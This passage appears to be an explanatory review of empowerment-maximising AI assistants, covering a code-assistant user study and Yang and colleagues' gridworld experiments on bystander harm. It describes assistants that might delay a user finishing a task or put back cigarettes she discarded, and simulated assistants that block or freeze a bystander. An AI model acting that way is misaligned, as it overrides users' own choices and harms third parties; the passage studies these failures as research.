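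In a study, 18 people each tried a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then with two assistants for 15 minutes each, in random order. One assistant was trained to stop at decisions, with η set to 4. The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained |
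|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% of participants | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted a larger share of the trained assistant's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21 for the untrained assistant. They seem to have liked being interrupted less often. The study compared the trained assistant only with an untrained one, so another method that taught the model to make fewer and shorter suggestions might have pleased them just as much. The researchers did not report whether participants solved more problems with either assistant.

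It is also debatable whether this assistant ignores the programmer's goal. Its training doesn't reward it for guessing the goal correctly, but it is instructed to infer what code she wants next. The method needs a language model that can predict how people like her write, but no access to the programmer herself.

### Options that a person does not want

People sometimes choose to have fewer options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and so will have less choice of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might try to prevent this.

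Effective empowerment is a partial answer, because it doesn't count options that a person never uses. But people may want to lose an option because they do use it. Suppose someone is trying to give up smoking and throws away her cigarettes. If she would still smoke on half of her breaks when she had cigarettes, having them would let her choice affect what happens next, so the assistant would have a reason to put them back.

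Finishing a task can also reduce a person's options. Someone with a letter in her hand can post it or keep it, which gives her 1 bit of influence. She loses that choice once she posts it, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment may gain by delaying her. This is less of a problem when finishing one task makes another possible, as when serving a soup frees a pot. Designers can also leave the last step to the person. In Ellis and colleagues' experiments, only the programmer could declare a program finished. The problem remains when the task ends for good and the assistant controls the last step.

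### Bystanders who lose influence

Designers also have to decide whose empowerment the assistant should increase. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to plan their own work. They measure the harm to a bystander as

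loss = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

The reference assistant acts at random. The researchers simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 by 5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then moved elsewhere. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another inferred her goal and helped her reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts for each row:

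| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. When assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps, the one that inferred the user's goal often froze her when she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to stop her because its estimate of empowerment already assumed that she would move at random.

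This objection therefore applies at least as much to assistants that infer goals. Their rates were higher in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in the last two.

The lower rates are hard to interpret for two reasons, though neither explains the 96%. First, the definition counts any loss, and the paper gives no minimum size, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could count as disempowering her in about half of the layouts by chance. Second, the definition compares the trained assistant with a random one. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left her there. She counts as disempowered because a random assistant might have moved the box, although she lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

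As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximises the sum of both people's empowerment. Helping only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

Maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment can still harm the bystander. Suppose that stacking boxes in a corridor raises the user's empowerment by 1 bit and lowers the bystander's by 0.6 bits. With equal weights, the assistant stacks the boxes. It refrains only if the bystander's empowerment is weighted more than 1.67 times as heavily as the user's. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct weight to look up. The assistant would also have to know which actions are open to every bystander, including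 people it has never worked with.
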